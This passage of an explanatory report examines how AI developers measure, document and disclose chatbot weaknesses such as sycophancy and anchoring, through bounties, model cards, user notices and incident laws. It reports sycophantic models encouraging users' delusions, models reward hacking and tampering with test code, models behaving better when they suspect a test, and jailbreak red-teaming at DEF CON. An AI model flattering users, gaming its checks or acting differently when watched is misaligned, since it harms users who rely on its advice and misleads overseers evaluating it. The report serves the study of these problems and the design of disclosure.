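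1 − 0.95²⁰ − (20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹) ≈ 0.26

A tester who tried ten groups in this way would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one apparent violation, even if the card was accurate. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could submit the failures and hide the successes. A developer that accepts reports from people using their own software doesn't have that record, so it would have to repeat the test with new questions.

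During the first day, the judges introduced two rewards: $50 for a single interesting failure and $500 for evidence of a systematic one. The smaller reward kept people interested, but it also encouraged them to produce jailbreaks in bulk. By the end of the day, the judges had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and required evidence of a more general failure.

The demand for evidence and the change of rules frustrated one security engineer. After several discussions with the judges, he won two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. His total of $2,350 was almost a third of the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments, so they recommend small rewards for single examples, with limits on how many a person can claim.

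The winner of the best-submission prize looked for a harmful use that the model card had failed to rule out. The card did not cover legal advice. The winner first tested whether OLMo would agree with common misreadings of the law, which is close to a test for sycophancy. It often did, but checking each answer took careful reading. The winner then asked about laws that did not exist, which made the answers easier to check because any summary of such a law had to be false. The judges asked for 20 different prompts instead of the original eight, and the finished report led them to add a warning about professional advice to the card.

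That change of method suggests a problem for any bounty on sycophancy. Testers who want to be paid have a reason to choose failures that are easy to verify, and it is easier to verify that a model made up a law than that its answer was subtly too agreeable. A developer that wanted reports on sycophancy would have to pay more for them or supply a grading method. McGregor and colleagues think the most valuable addition to the event's software would have been a way for participants to label the model's answers themselves.

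The staff also discovered a mistake in their own system. WildGuard was supposed to stop harmful requests, but they had connected it so that it only instructed OLMo to refuse, and OLMo didn't always do so. Participants couldn't see this setting. They were testing a particular combination of two models, and their results might not have applied to either model in another product. Findings about sycophancy might not transfer between products either, because sycophancy varies between a developer's public app and its programming interface.

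The exercise has limits as a model for a permanent program. Staff and volunteers coached participants in person, which a company could not easily do for thousands of strangers online. The participants were mostly hackers and concentrated on getting past safeguards, so the event provides little evidence of how many ordinary users would report bad advice. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a company that cannot judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use. That might work for legal advice, but people use chatbots for personal advice so widely that a prohibition would be hard to take seriously.

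### Too many reports and too few reviewers

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have published advice on programs for reporting "safeguard bypasses", which include jailbreaks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the agencies broadly welcome these programs but warn that sorting and managing the reports can take considerable effort. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* says a developer without mature security and disclosure processes may mishandle reports. The agencies drew on their own research and on experience of judging a contest in attacking AI agents, not on a comparison of programs that succeeded and failed.

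If each of the 200 DEF CON reports had needed an hour of expert review, the work would have occupied 12 or 13 judges for two eight-hour days. To limit the work, the judges fully reviewed only reports that had passed the quick checks. In some submissions, they found that the participant's own data contradicted the argument. McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system that would give priority to people whose earlier reports were sound.

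A filter that favors experienced hackers can work poorly for reports of behavioral weaknesses. A nurse who notices that a chatbot gives in too easily about doses has no record on a bounty platform, so the filter could rank the nurse's report near the bottom. A developer could avoid this by sorting reports by the harm described as well as the reporter's history.

Unclear scope adds to the workload, because people who can't tell what a developer wants will send whatever they have. The agencies advise developers to define the scope clearly, to deal with the weaknesses they find internally before opening a program, and to make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique identifier. They don't say how to judge severity when nobody knows how a model will be used. A tendency to back down is much more serious in a pharmacy than in a trivia game, but the developer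 may receive the same report about both.

To follow this advice for sycophancy, a developer would first measure how sycophantic its model is and publish the result with the program's rules. Suppose it found that its chatbot abandons 5% of correct answers when a user objects without giving evidence. A tester who reported another example of this would earn nothing. A tester who showed that the rate rises to 40% on medical questions would have found something the developer didn't know, and both sides could tell from the published figure that the report deserved a reward.

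## Writing the weakness into a model card or system card

A developer that has measured how often its chatbot abandons correct answers can include the figure in the model card or system card released with the model, so deployers can read it before they build anything. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published sycophancy scores, but these don't show how often a deployer's own product would fail.

### From two pages to three hundred

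Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a page or two to accompany a trained model. It would state what the model was for, which uses to avoid, how well it performed and on what data. One of their sample cards, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate error rates for groups such as older men and younger women, because a good average can hide poor performance for some people. Someone choosing a smile detector could check whether it worked on faces like those in their photographs.

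Today's system cards are much longer. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, according to programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026). Their purpose has also changed. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* describes GPT-4's documentation as relying on vivid examples of risks and accounts of how OpenAI had reduced them. The documents for Claude 4 and Meta's Muse Spark rely more on risk thresholds, scorecards and outside evaluations, and mainly explain why the developer judged the model safe enough to release. A pharmacy that wants to know whether the model will back down when challenged about a dose needs something closer to the 2019 card.

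Google still calls its documents model cards. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind says such cards are meant to give "essential information", including known limitations, and hopes the added detail will help developers who build on the model.

### What developers report about sycophancy and judgment

Anthropic measured sycophancy in Mythos 5.1 with an automated audit. Other Claude models played the user, and anyone else involved, in about 4,100 simulated investigations. A judge model scored each one on several dozen behaviors, including sycophancy, which Anthropic defined as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". Mythos 5.1 scored as less sycophantic overall than earlier Claude models.

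The judge scored nearly every conversation for every behavior, even where the behavior was unlikely to arise. Anthropic therefore warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Suppose a model's sycophancy score rose from 2 to 6 out of 10 in medical conversations, which made up 5% of the audit. The average would rise by only 0.2, and the pharmacy could not see the problem in a chart of averages.

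Anthropic also ran a test called MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure from a user or from its standing instructions. Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK's 904 prompts than other recent Claude models. Anthropic traced the decline to standing instructions that asked for claims the model recognized as false but considered fairly harmless, such as that the moon landing was faked. Neither the audit nor MASK separately measures how often the model drops a correct answer when a user merely doubts it.

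The card's table of contents lists no test for anchoring. The closest is a test of whether Claude favors its own work. When Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of bad behavior, its scores were about 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient if it was told that another copy of Claude had produced them. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a finding about the newer Mythos 5.2 from a biology exercise in Anthropic's card. The model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new a minor variation on existing work was. This is a useful caution for a laboratory, but it doesn't include how often the failures occurred.

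OpenAI reported sycophancy figures in its GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025. On a prepared test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In an early measurement of real ChatGPT use, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Figures from real use are especially valuable because sycophancy differs between the public app and the API. But a relative reduction doesn't give the remaining rate. A 69% reduction would leave sycophancy in 3.1% of conversations if GPT-4o's rate had been 10%, but in 0.31% if it had been 1%.

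Other safety results also lack absolute numbers. In a safety summary, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The MIT AI Agent Index, a catalog of information about AI agents, notes that Google gave no absolute numbers when it reported tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro against its usage policy.

Developers give firmer figures for resistance to hidden instructions. The table compares how useful several published results would be to a deployer.

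| Model | Subject | Form of the result | What a deployer could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Sycophancy | Described test, chart of relative scores | Choose between Claude versions |
| Mythos 5.1 | Believing unproven claims of permission | Described test, chart of relative scores | Add a separate permission check |
| Mythos 5.1 | Favoring its own work | Number (0.1 out of 10) | Largely disregard the effect when using it as a grader |
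| Fable 5.1 | Hidden instructions in web pages | Counts, with and without safeguards | Estimate the risk and turn the safeguards on |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Sycophancy | General remark ("markedly improved") | Very little |
| GPT-5 | Sycophancy | Test score, relative change in real use | Prefer it to GPT-4o |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Breaches of usage policy | Relative change | Very little |

The counts for hidden instructions are the easiest to act on because Anthropic states how many attempts it made and which safeguards were running. It could report sycophancy the same way, for example by stating how many correct answers the model abandoned in 1,000 challenges.

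Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 shows why a deployer should read the individual results as well as the general trend. On every test of hidden instructions in the card, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better. But without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, it refused malicious requests as an agent less often than any other model in the comparison.

### Tests by a competitor

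In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. Anthropic ran simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and with its own Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. It found every model except o3 sycophantic to some degree. In the worst cases, a model first questioned a simulated user's delusion and suggested seeking help, but began encouraging the delusion after the user had ignored this advice for several turns. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially prone to this. OpenAI's tests of Claude focused on other subjects, including jailbreaks and invented facts.

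Anthropic had no commercial reason to rank its own leading model among the worst, so that result is more credible than a favorable one would have been. The comparison between companies is weaker because Anthropic had developed its tests mostly on Claude, and both companies switched off some safeguards that ordinary users would have had. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 by the time the results appeared. For a deployer, the most useful finding is probably the slow change over several turns, since a single-turn test would miss it.

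A developer's card can also include outside tests. The card for Mythos 5.2 includes a summary by the evaluator METR. METR (2026) explains that it wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The unpaid evaluation covered the model's ability to do AI research, so it does not check Anthropic's results on sycophancy.

### What the transparency index measures

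*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a project that scores AI developers on how much they reveal. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The drop partly reflects changes in the index rather than greater secrecy. Stanford CRFM's project overview, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, explains that the 2025 edition raised the standard for several of the 100 indicators and scored some companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time.

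Companies tended to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks but gave limited information about their methods. The charts and relative scores for sycophancy similarly come with little information about how they were produced. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people used their models after release and with what effects. Missing information about use and effects matters for behavioral weaknesses because users discover many of them before the developer does.

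xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14. According to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), neither company disclosed anything about the risks of its models or the steps it took to reduce them. The institute concludes that openness depends mainly on each company's own priorities, not on industry-wide incentives.

The index measures disclosure, so a low score doesn't show that a model behaves badly. The scores are also getting old. Stanford CRFM lists Claude 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 among the models they are based on, and all four have successors.

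Good documentation is especially important for models that people can download, because a company that runs its own copy may lack the developer's filters. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven developers had published about testing for dangerous abilities. It listed more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek-R1, a downloadable model. It does not cover flattery or anchoring. A company with its own copy can at least test the model as often as it likes and be sure that the version hasn't changed.

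### How much detail to print

A card entry can contain anything from a bare admission of the weakness to the complete test. The examples in this table come from the invented purchasing assistant.

| Level of detail | Example | What users and deployers gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakness exists | Estimates may follow the seller's price | A reason to run their own test | A hint about what to try |
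| Rate and conditions | Index 0.3 for secondhand goods with no list price | A basis for comparing models and choosing safeguards | An idea of which models and purchases to target |
| Sample exchanges | The same negotiation opened at $100 and at $500 | Help in recognizing the problem | Wording to copy |
| Full test prompts | All 40 items in all 10 phrasings | A way to repeat the measurement and check a safeguard | Material for tuning an attack |

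Disclosing only that a model is sycophantic does little to help anyone choose between chatbots, because almost all of them are sycophantic to some degree. Reporting a rate and the conditions under which it was measured can help a deployer make a decision. Suppose a deployer expects the purchasing assistant to value 1,000 items from sellers who have each inflated their opening price by $50. At an index of 0.3, the estimates will be about $15 too high, and the deployer will lose $15,000 if the assistant pays the whole difference. Having a person check each purchase for $4 would cost $4,000, so the checks would pay for themselves if they prevented a little over a quarter of the loss.

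Sellers could do the same arithmetic, but they would lose some sales by asking too much.

Sample exchanges make a definition concrete. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic prints a shortened training transcript to show what it means by a model being aware that it is being graded. An example of anchoring would need two negotiations, because one alone would look normal. Publishing examples of ordinary flattery is harmless, but publishing an example of an attack that depends on an odd phrase would reveal how to carry it out.

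Printing all the prompts would let outsiders check the developer's figures, but it has two costs besides any help to attackers.

### Spoiled tests and learned behavior

Prompts on the public web can end up in the training data of later models. Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 partly on public web text, and its knowledge extends to June 2026. A model that has trained on a test may do well on those questions without improving on others. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues measured this by writing more than 1,000 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular published set. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, although the leading models showed little sign of this.

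Models that browse the web can also find leaked answers during a test. Anthropic added a note about this to its card for Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran the affected problems, the model still solved 8 of 11. Familiarity with a test can also make a model look worse, as it did in Bose's version of Asch's experiment.

A developer can limit the damage from publishing test prompts by keeping some back, as Transluce sometimes does when it reports a weakness. If the sycophancy rate then falls from 15% to 5% on the published prompts but only to 14% on the unpublished ones, the new version has learned the test without becoming much less sycophantic. A developer can also write new tests after training has finished. When OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra card, it identified which of its alignment tests it had written after training.

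The other drawback is that a model might learn to behave as published text describes. In January 2025, Anthropic researchers reported training models on two sets of artificial documents. One set described Claude as often reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly, and the other described it as rarely doing so. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking. Models trained on the first set became more sycophantic and sometimes tampered with the code that tested their work. Further training, similar to what commercial models receive, removed the most severe behaviors.

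Tice and colleagues found a similar effect in 2026 when they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Adding text about misbehaving AI to the training data made the models misbehave more, while adding text about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%.

Both experiments used large collections of documents about AI behavior, whereas a card entry is a few paragraphs in an enormous body of training text. One entry is therefore unlikely to change a model noticeably. The risk would grow if thousands of articles repeated that a particular model always gives in. Developers can filter such pages out of their own training data, but they can't make competitors do the same.

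### A sample entry

An entry for the invented purchasing assistant could read as follows. All of its figures are made up.

> **Known limitation: price estimates follow the seller's opening price.** When the assistant values secondhand goods with no list price, its estimate rises by about 30 cents for each extra dollar in the seller's first message. This is an anchoring index of 0.3 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.36), the gap between median estimates divided by the gap between opening prices. The index is still 0.2 when the same figures appear as an order number, so most of the effect does not come from treating the price as evidence. The developer tested version 3.2 through the API at default settings from November 2 to 6, 2026, using 40 new items in 10 phrasings, with opening prices of $100 and $500. The test did not cover new goods, prices that arrive later in a negotiation, or the public app.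 Deployers should have the assistant record a valuation before it sees the seller's price, and a person should approve any later increase above a fixed amount. Telling the assistant to ignore the price lowered the index only to 0.25. The developer withholds the test items so it can reuse them on later versions, but deployers can ask it to run them on their own products. The next test is due before version 3.3 is released.

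The entry gives a seller no new method. Without the sentence about untested conditions, a deployer might assume that the assistant values new goods correctly. The entry also reports that telling the assistant to ignore the price barely works, so deployers know not to rely on that easy fix.

### How cards fail

A model card can't help anyone who has to choose a model before the card is published. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, although the company had committed at a summit in Seoul to publish its models' capabilities and limitations. On April 2, a spokesperson had described the card as "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16, and in it Google put off a detailed technical report until a later release.

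Readers also can't safely compare scores from different cards. Anthropic used Claude Mythos 5 to judge the audit of Mythos 5.1, so audits from before Mythos 5 existed must have had a different judge. Anthropic has also added scenarios. A lower sycophancy score in a newer card could therefore come from a change in the judge or the scenarios rather than in the model. To compare models fairly, a developer has to run them through the same test, as Anthropic does within each audit.

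Developers mostly choose and run the tests themselves. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house and lists several blind spots in its audit, including a shortage of very long conversations and of languages other than English. The shortage of long conversations is a particular problem when testing for sycophancy, because the worst cases in the 2025 tests developed slowly.

A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. A judge with access to readings of the model's internal activity concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's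 behavior. If the model flatters people less when it suspects a test, it will flatter real users more than its published score indicates.

Important results can be hard to find in a long card or when they are spread over several documents. On June 10, 2026, the day after Anthropic published the 319-page card for Fable 5, Willison linked to a post by Jonathon Ready about a passage on new measures to limit the model's help with developing AI. In the post's title, Ready warned users that they would never know if Claude Fable stopped helping them. The passage concerned a deliberate restriction, but a weakness could be just as easy to miss. Google spreads its account of Gemini 3 Pro over a model card, a safety report and a supplement on methods, according to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*. For the known limitations of Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a robotics model, Google DeepMind (2026)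 refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

An accurate card goes out of date when the product changes. On June 11, Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card to describe a changed safeguard, which now passed the affected requests to an Opus model. Anthropic listed the revisions in a changelog at the front, so returning readers could see what had changed. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives one date for each card, such as October 13, 2026 for Gemini 4 Argon, so readers can see that a card was updated but not what changed.

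For a measured weakness, the changelog could keep the old figure beside the new one. If version 3.3 of the invented assistant had an index of 0.18 on the same withheld items, a deployer could see that anchoring had fallen by 40% and decide whether a person still needed to approve the assistant's purchases.

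## Telling users and authorities after harm

A model card contains only what the developer knew when writing it. If a weakness is discovered once people are using the model, the developer has to decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. A sycophantic update to GPT-4o is an unusually well-documented example, because OpenAI published its own account of the mistake.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

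OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training favors answers that score well on a combination of reward signals. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

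Giving user ratings more weight can make a flattering answer outscore a frank one. Suppose the frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 30% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68.

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-deployment checks tested for it. OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the model had just been trained to earn.

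The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for April 25 described "subtle changes" that made the model better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes. In the April 29 entry, OpenAI gave sycophancy as the reason for reversing the update. In a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In a longer account on May 2, it acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive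 actions, and that such behavior could raise mental health concerns.

OpenAI explained the cause within about a week of the release, which is fast for a company describing its own error. Neither statement included a rate, an estimate of how many people had received harmful advice, or a suggestion that users review decisions they had made with ChatGPT that weekend.

### Whether later notices listed limitations

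On May 2, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to treat behavioral problems as grounds for blocking a release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to explain the known limitations of each one. The first notices after that explained limitations, but most later ones did not.

| Update | Main change announced | Known limitations in the notice |
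|---|---|---|
| Advanced Voice, June 2025 | More natural speech | Uneven tone, unintended sounds resembling ads or gibberish |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | Longer reasoning | Missing features, such as image generation |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | Better support for people in distress | None |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, January and February 2026 | More conversational, then more measured | None |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Fewer caveats and teaser phrases | None |
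| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | More focused and accurate answers | None |
| GPT-6, October 7, 2026 | Interactive answers | None about behavior |
| GPT-6, October 29, 2026 | Shorter and less flattering answers | None |

OpenAI's August announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), refers readers to a system card for details of safety testing. It reports that, on a set of financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. It also says the model will offer a correction when agreement would not be useful, but gives no figure for how often it does.

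In its October 29 note, OpenAI said an update was meant to reduce "overly flattering language" for Free, Go and signed-out users. The note appears in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's own pages. The update did not change the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Free and Go users have GPT-6 Luna while Plus and Pro users have GPT-6 Sol, so Luna may have been the more flattering of the two. Plus subscribers can't tell from the note whether that is why their model was left unchanged.

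OpenAI has also been late to disclose some small changes. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. Its model notes have no earlier entry for that version. On January 10, 2026, it shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers, and accidentally did the same for the Extended setting. OpenAI first mentioned this in its model notes on February 4, 25 days later.

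OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that it would like to tell users exactly how a model's responses had changed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. That is a weaker reason for not describing changes in sycophancy now that the company has a test for it. Each notice could include one line with the old and new scores on that test.

### What 42 attorneys general demanded

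In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot outputs. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as makers of companion chatbots such as Replika. The attorneys general linked chatbots to several deaths, hospitalizations for psychosis and cases of poisoning. They made 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by January 16, 2026.

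Several of the letter's demands concern what companies tell users and the public. Companies would permanently display a clear warning on the screen where people type. They would publish a log of incidents and corrections, along with a response timeline, with a suggested 24 hours for high-risk outputs. After detecting a problem, they would publish the specific changes they made to training data, fine-tuning and evaluations. They would also publish the number of complaints about sycophancy. The tenth demand is that companies "promptly, clearly, and directly" notify users exposed to potentially harmful outputs.

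A direct notice could work better than a permanent banner because it would tell a specific person about a specific conversation, much as a recall letter tells owners about their car. In earlier experiments, permanent banners lowered people's trust without clearly changing their behavior. Researchers would have to test direct notices separately.

The letter's definitions make the tenth demand very broad. A "delusional" output is one that is false or likely to mislead, which, read literally, includes every factual mistake. OpenAI reported a billion weekly users in August 2026. If one in a hundred received one potentially harmful false answer a week, the company would have to send ten million notices weekly, and people would soon ignore them. A workable rule needs a severity threshold, which the letter leaves the companies to set.

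The first public answers were cautious. Friedman (2025), in *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*, reported that OpenAI was reviewing the letter and shared the attorneys general's concerns, while Microsoft declined to comment. The letter asked companies to email replies to four officials, so a company could make or refuse commitments without the public finding out.

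The states then turned to stronger measures. In June, Moon's *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (2026) reported that a coalition was asking the company for documents. On October 14, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. Five of the eight (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia) had signed the letter, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

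### Finding the people who were exposed

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have sent a message to every account that used the model between April 24 and the end of the rollback. This would have required only a record of which version answered each conversation. But many of those people had probably asked about recipes or homework, and a message to all of them would have been easy to dismiss.

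A more selective method is to search stored conversations with software that detects harmful agreement. Suppose 1% of 10 million conversations contain it. If the software finds 80% of those 100,000 conversations and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the developer would send 80,000 correct notices and 198,000 mistaken ones. Only about 29% of the notices would go to users who needed them.

The developer could search only conversations about subjects such as medicine, money and violence. If there were 500,000 of these and 10% were harmful, the same software would produce 40,000 correct notices and 9,000 mistaken ones, so about 82% of the recipients would have needed one. But nobody would warn the people in the other 50,000 harmful conversations, which were about other subjects. All these figures are invented, but the difficulty arises whenever harmful conversations are rare.

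Asking users to report the problem themselves would miss many cases, since half of the participants in one earlier study did not notice that a chatbot was highly sycophantic. Searching stored conversations for affected users would mean examining people's most private conversations, including those of people in distress, for a purpose they may not expect. The search can't cover conversations the developer has deleted, and the developer may have no way to contact someone who used the chatbot without signing in. If the conversation took place in another company's product, the developer often knows only the deployer. It would have to give the deployer the dates and the affected version, and the deployer would have to find the affected customers.

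A mistaken notice can also do harm, for example by making someone distrust sound advice to keep taking a medicine. The notice should therefore ask the person to check the advice instead of declaring it wrong. An invented example for the GPT-4o case might read:

> From April 24 to 29, ChatGPT was more likely than usual to agree with you and encourage plans without mentioning their risks. During that time, you discussed a change to your medication. Please check its advice with a doctor or pharmacist before you act on it. If you have already made the change, contact one of them today. We have restored the earlier version. You can reread the conversation here.

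The developer should show the sentence about medication only after the user signs in, because other people may see an email or a phone alert.

A deployer can more easily trace who was exposed to anchoring when an agent has spent money. It can list the purchases made with the affected version, compare each opening price with what the agent paid, and contact the customers who probably lost the most.

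### What the incident reporting laws cover

The newest AI laws in the United States and Europe set deadlines for reporting incidents to authorities, but nearly all cases of sycophancy and anchoring fall below the reporting thresholds.

| Law | Whom it covers | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A "critical safety incident", such as a catastrophe or a loss of control that causes injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
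| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health | Without undue delay |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | No incident report | Yearly figures on crisis referrals, from July 2027 |

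The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as helping to make a weapon or evading the developer's control. The law's findings also concentrate on catastrophic risk. Its general deadline for reports is longer than the one in an earlier California bill, which would have required them within 72 hours (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*).

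New York adopted the shorter deadline, 72 hours. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says they included a definition of large developers based on revenue. The deadline remained one of the main differences between the two laws, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

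According to a summary by the insurance publisher IRMI, a New York report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. The list does not include the number of people affected or any advice for them. IRMI adds that members of the public can also report incidents.

The EU's threshold for reporting is lower, since one death can be enough. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives signatories 10 days to make a first report of a death and 15 days for serious harm to a person's physical or mental health. The shortest limit is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

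Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief that a prescribed medicine is poison, and the user stops taking it and dies. This would almost certainly not be a critical safety incident in California, because only one person died and nobody lost control of the model. In the EU, the developer might have to report the death if the model has systemic risk and the developer finds that the model probably contributed. If the user had only become more convinced of the belief, none of the four laws would require a report.

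SB 243, in force since January 2026, is more relevant because it covers companion chatbots. It requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could think otherwise, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue. But an operator can comply without disclosing that its chatbot agrees too readily. None of the four laws requires a developer to tell the exposed users themselves.

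### Consumer protection and the duty to warn

Older, more general laws cover more cases. In their letter, the state attorneys general cite duties to warn users of risks, to avoid marketing defective products, and to refrain from unfair or deceptive practices. These duties don't depend on the computing power used in training or on a minimum number of deaths. But they give developers less certainty, because courts decide afterwards whether a warning was adequate and timely.

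The October lawsuits rely on consumer protection law. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia while pretending to be agreeable and compassionate (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states also allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust (Newsroom America, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young people, that no system can be perfect, and that it would add more safeguards. The courts have yet to rule on the allegations.

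In product liability, a seller can have a duty to warn even after a sale. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that many courts consult, this duty depends on whether the seller knew or should have known of a substantial risk, whether the people at risk can be identified and are probably unaware of the danger, whether a warning could reach and help them, and whether the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them. A developer with user accounts and conversation records can reach people much more easily than a maker of kitchen knives can. The burden is easier to justify when a weakness affects medical advice than when it leads a model to overpraise a poem.

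Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product under product liability law. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over Character.AI proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. The ruling came early in the case, and other courts may decide differently.

The law firm Fox Rothschild, commenting on the attorneys general's letter, warned that companies using a chatbot they did not develop may also be liable, as the business facing the consumer. It advised them to check how the supplier monitors and corrects problems. A pharmacy, for example, can warn its customers only about weaknesses it knows of, so it has good reason to require prompt notice from the developer in its contract.

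### When a notice becomes evidence

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update was unusually candid, and the attorneys general used it against the industry. Their letter cites the account twice, once to support its statement that developers "admit" sycophancy can raise safety concerns. The letter's definition of sycophancy repeats OpenAI's list of effects, from validating doubts to reinforcing negative emotions, almost word for word. A lawyer who read both documents could reasonably advise the next developer to disclose less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspected that a similar fear of lawsuits kept companies silent about jailbreaks.

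American evidence law only partly reduces this risk. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents a plaintiff from using a later repair or warning to prove that a product was defective or needed a warning. Many courts don't extend this protection to a company's own investigation of what went wrong, and state rules vary. A developer can therefore take less legal risk by restoring an old version of a model than by explaining why the new one failed.

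Silence also has legal risks. Plaintiffs and investigators can demand internal documents, as the states' coalition did in June, and a company is worse off if those documents show that it knew of a danger and told nobody than if it had published an explanation. A company can't reliably protect itself by avoiding tests so that no record exists, because the duty to warn can also cover risks it should have known about. People also continue to be harmed while the company says nothing.

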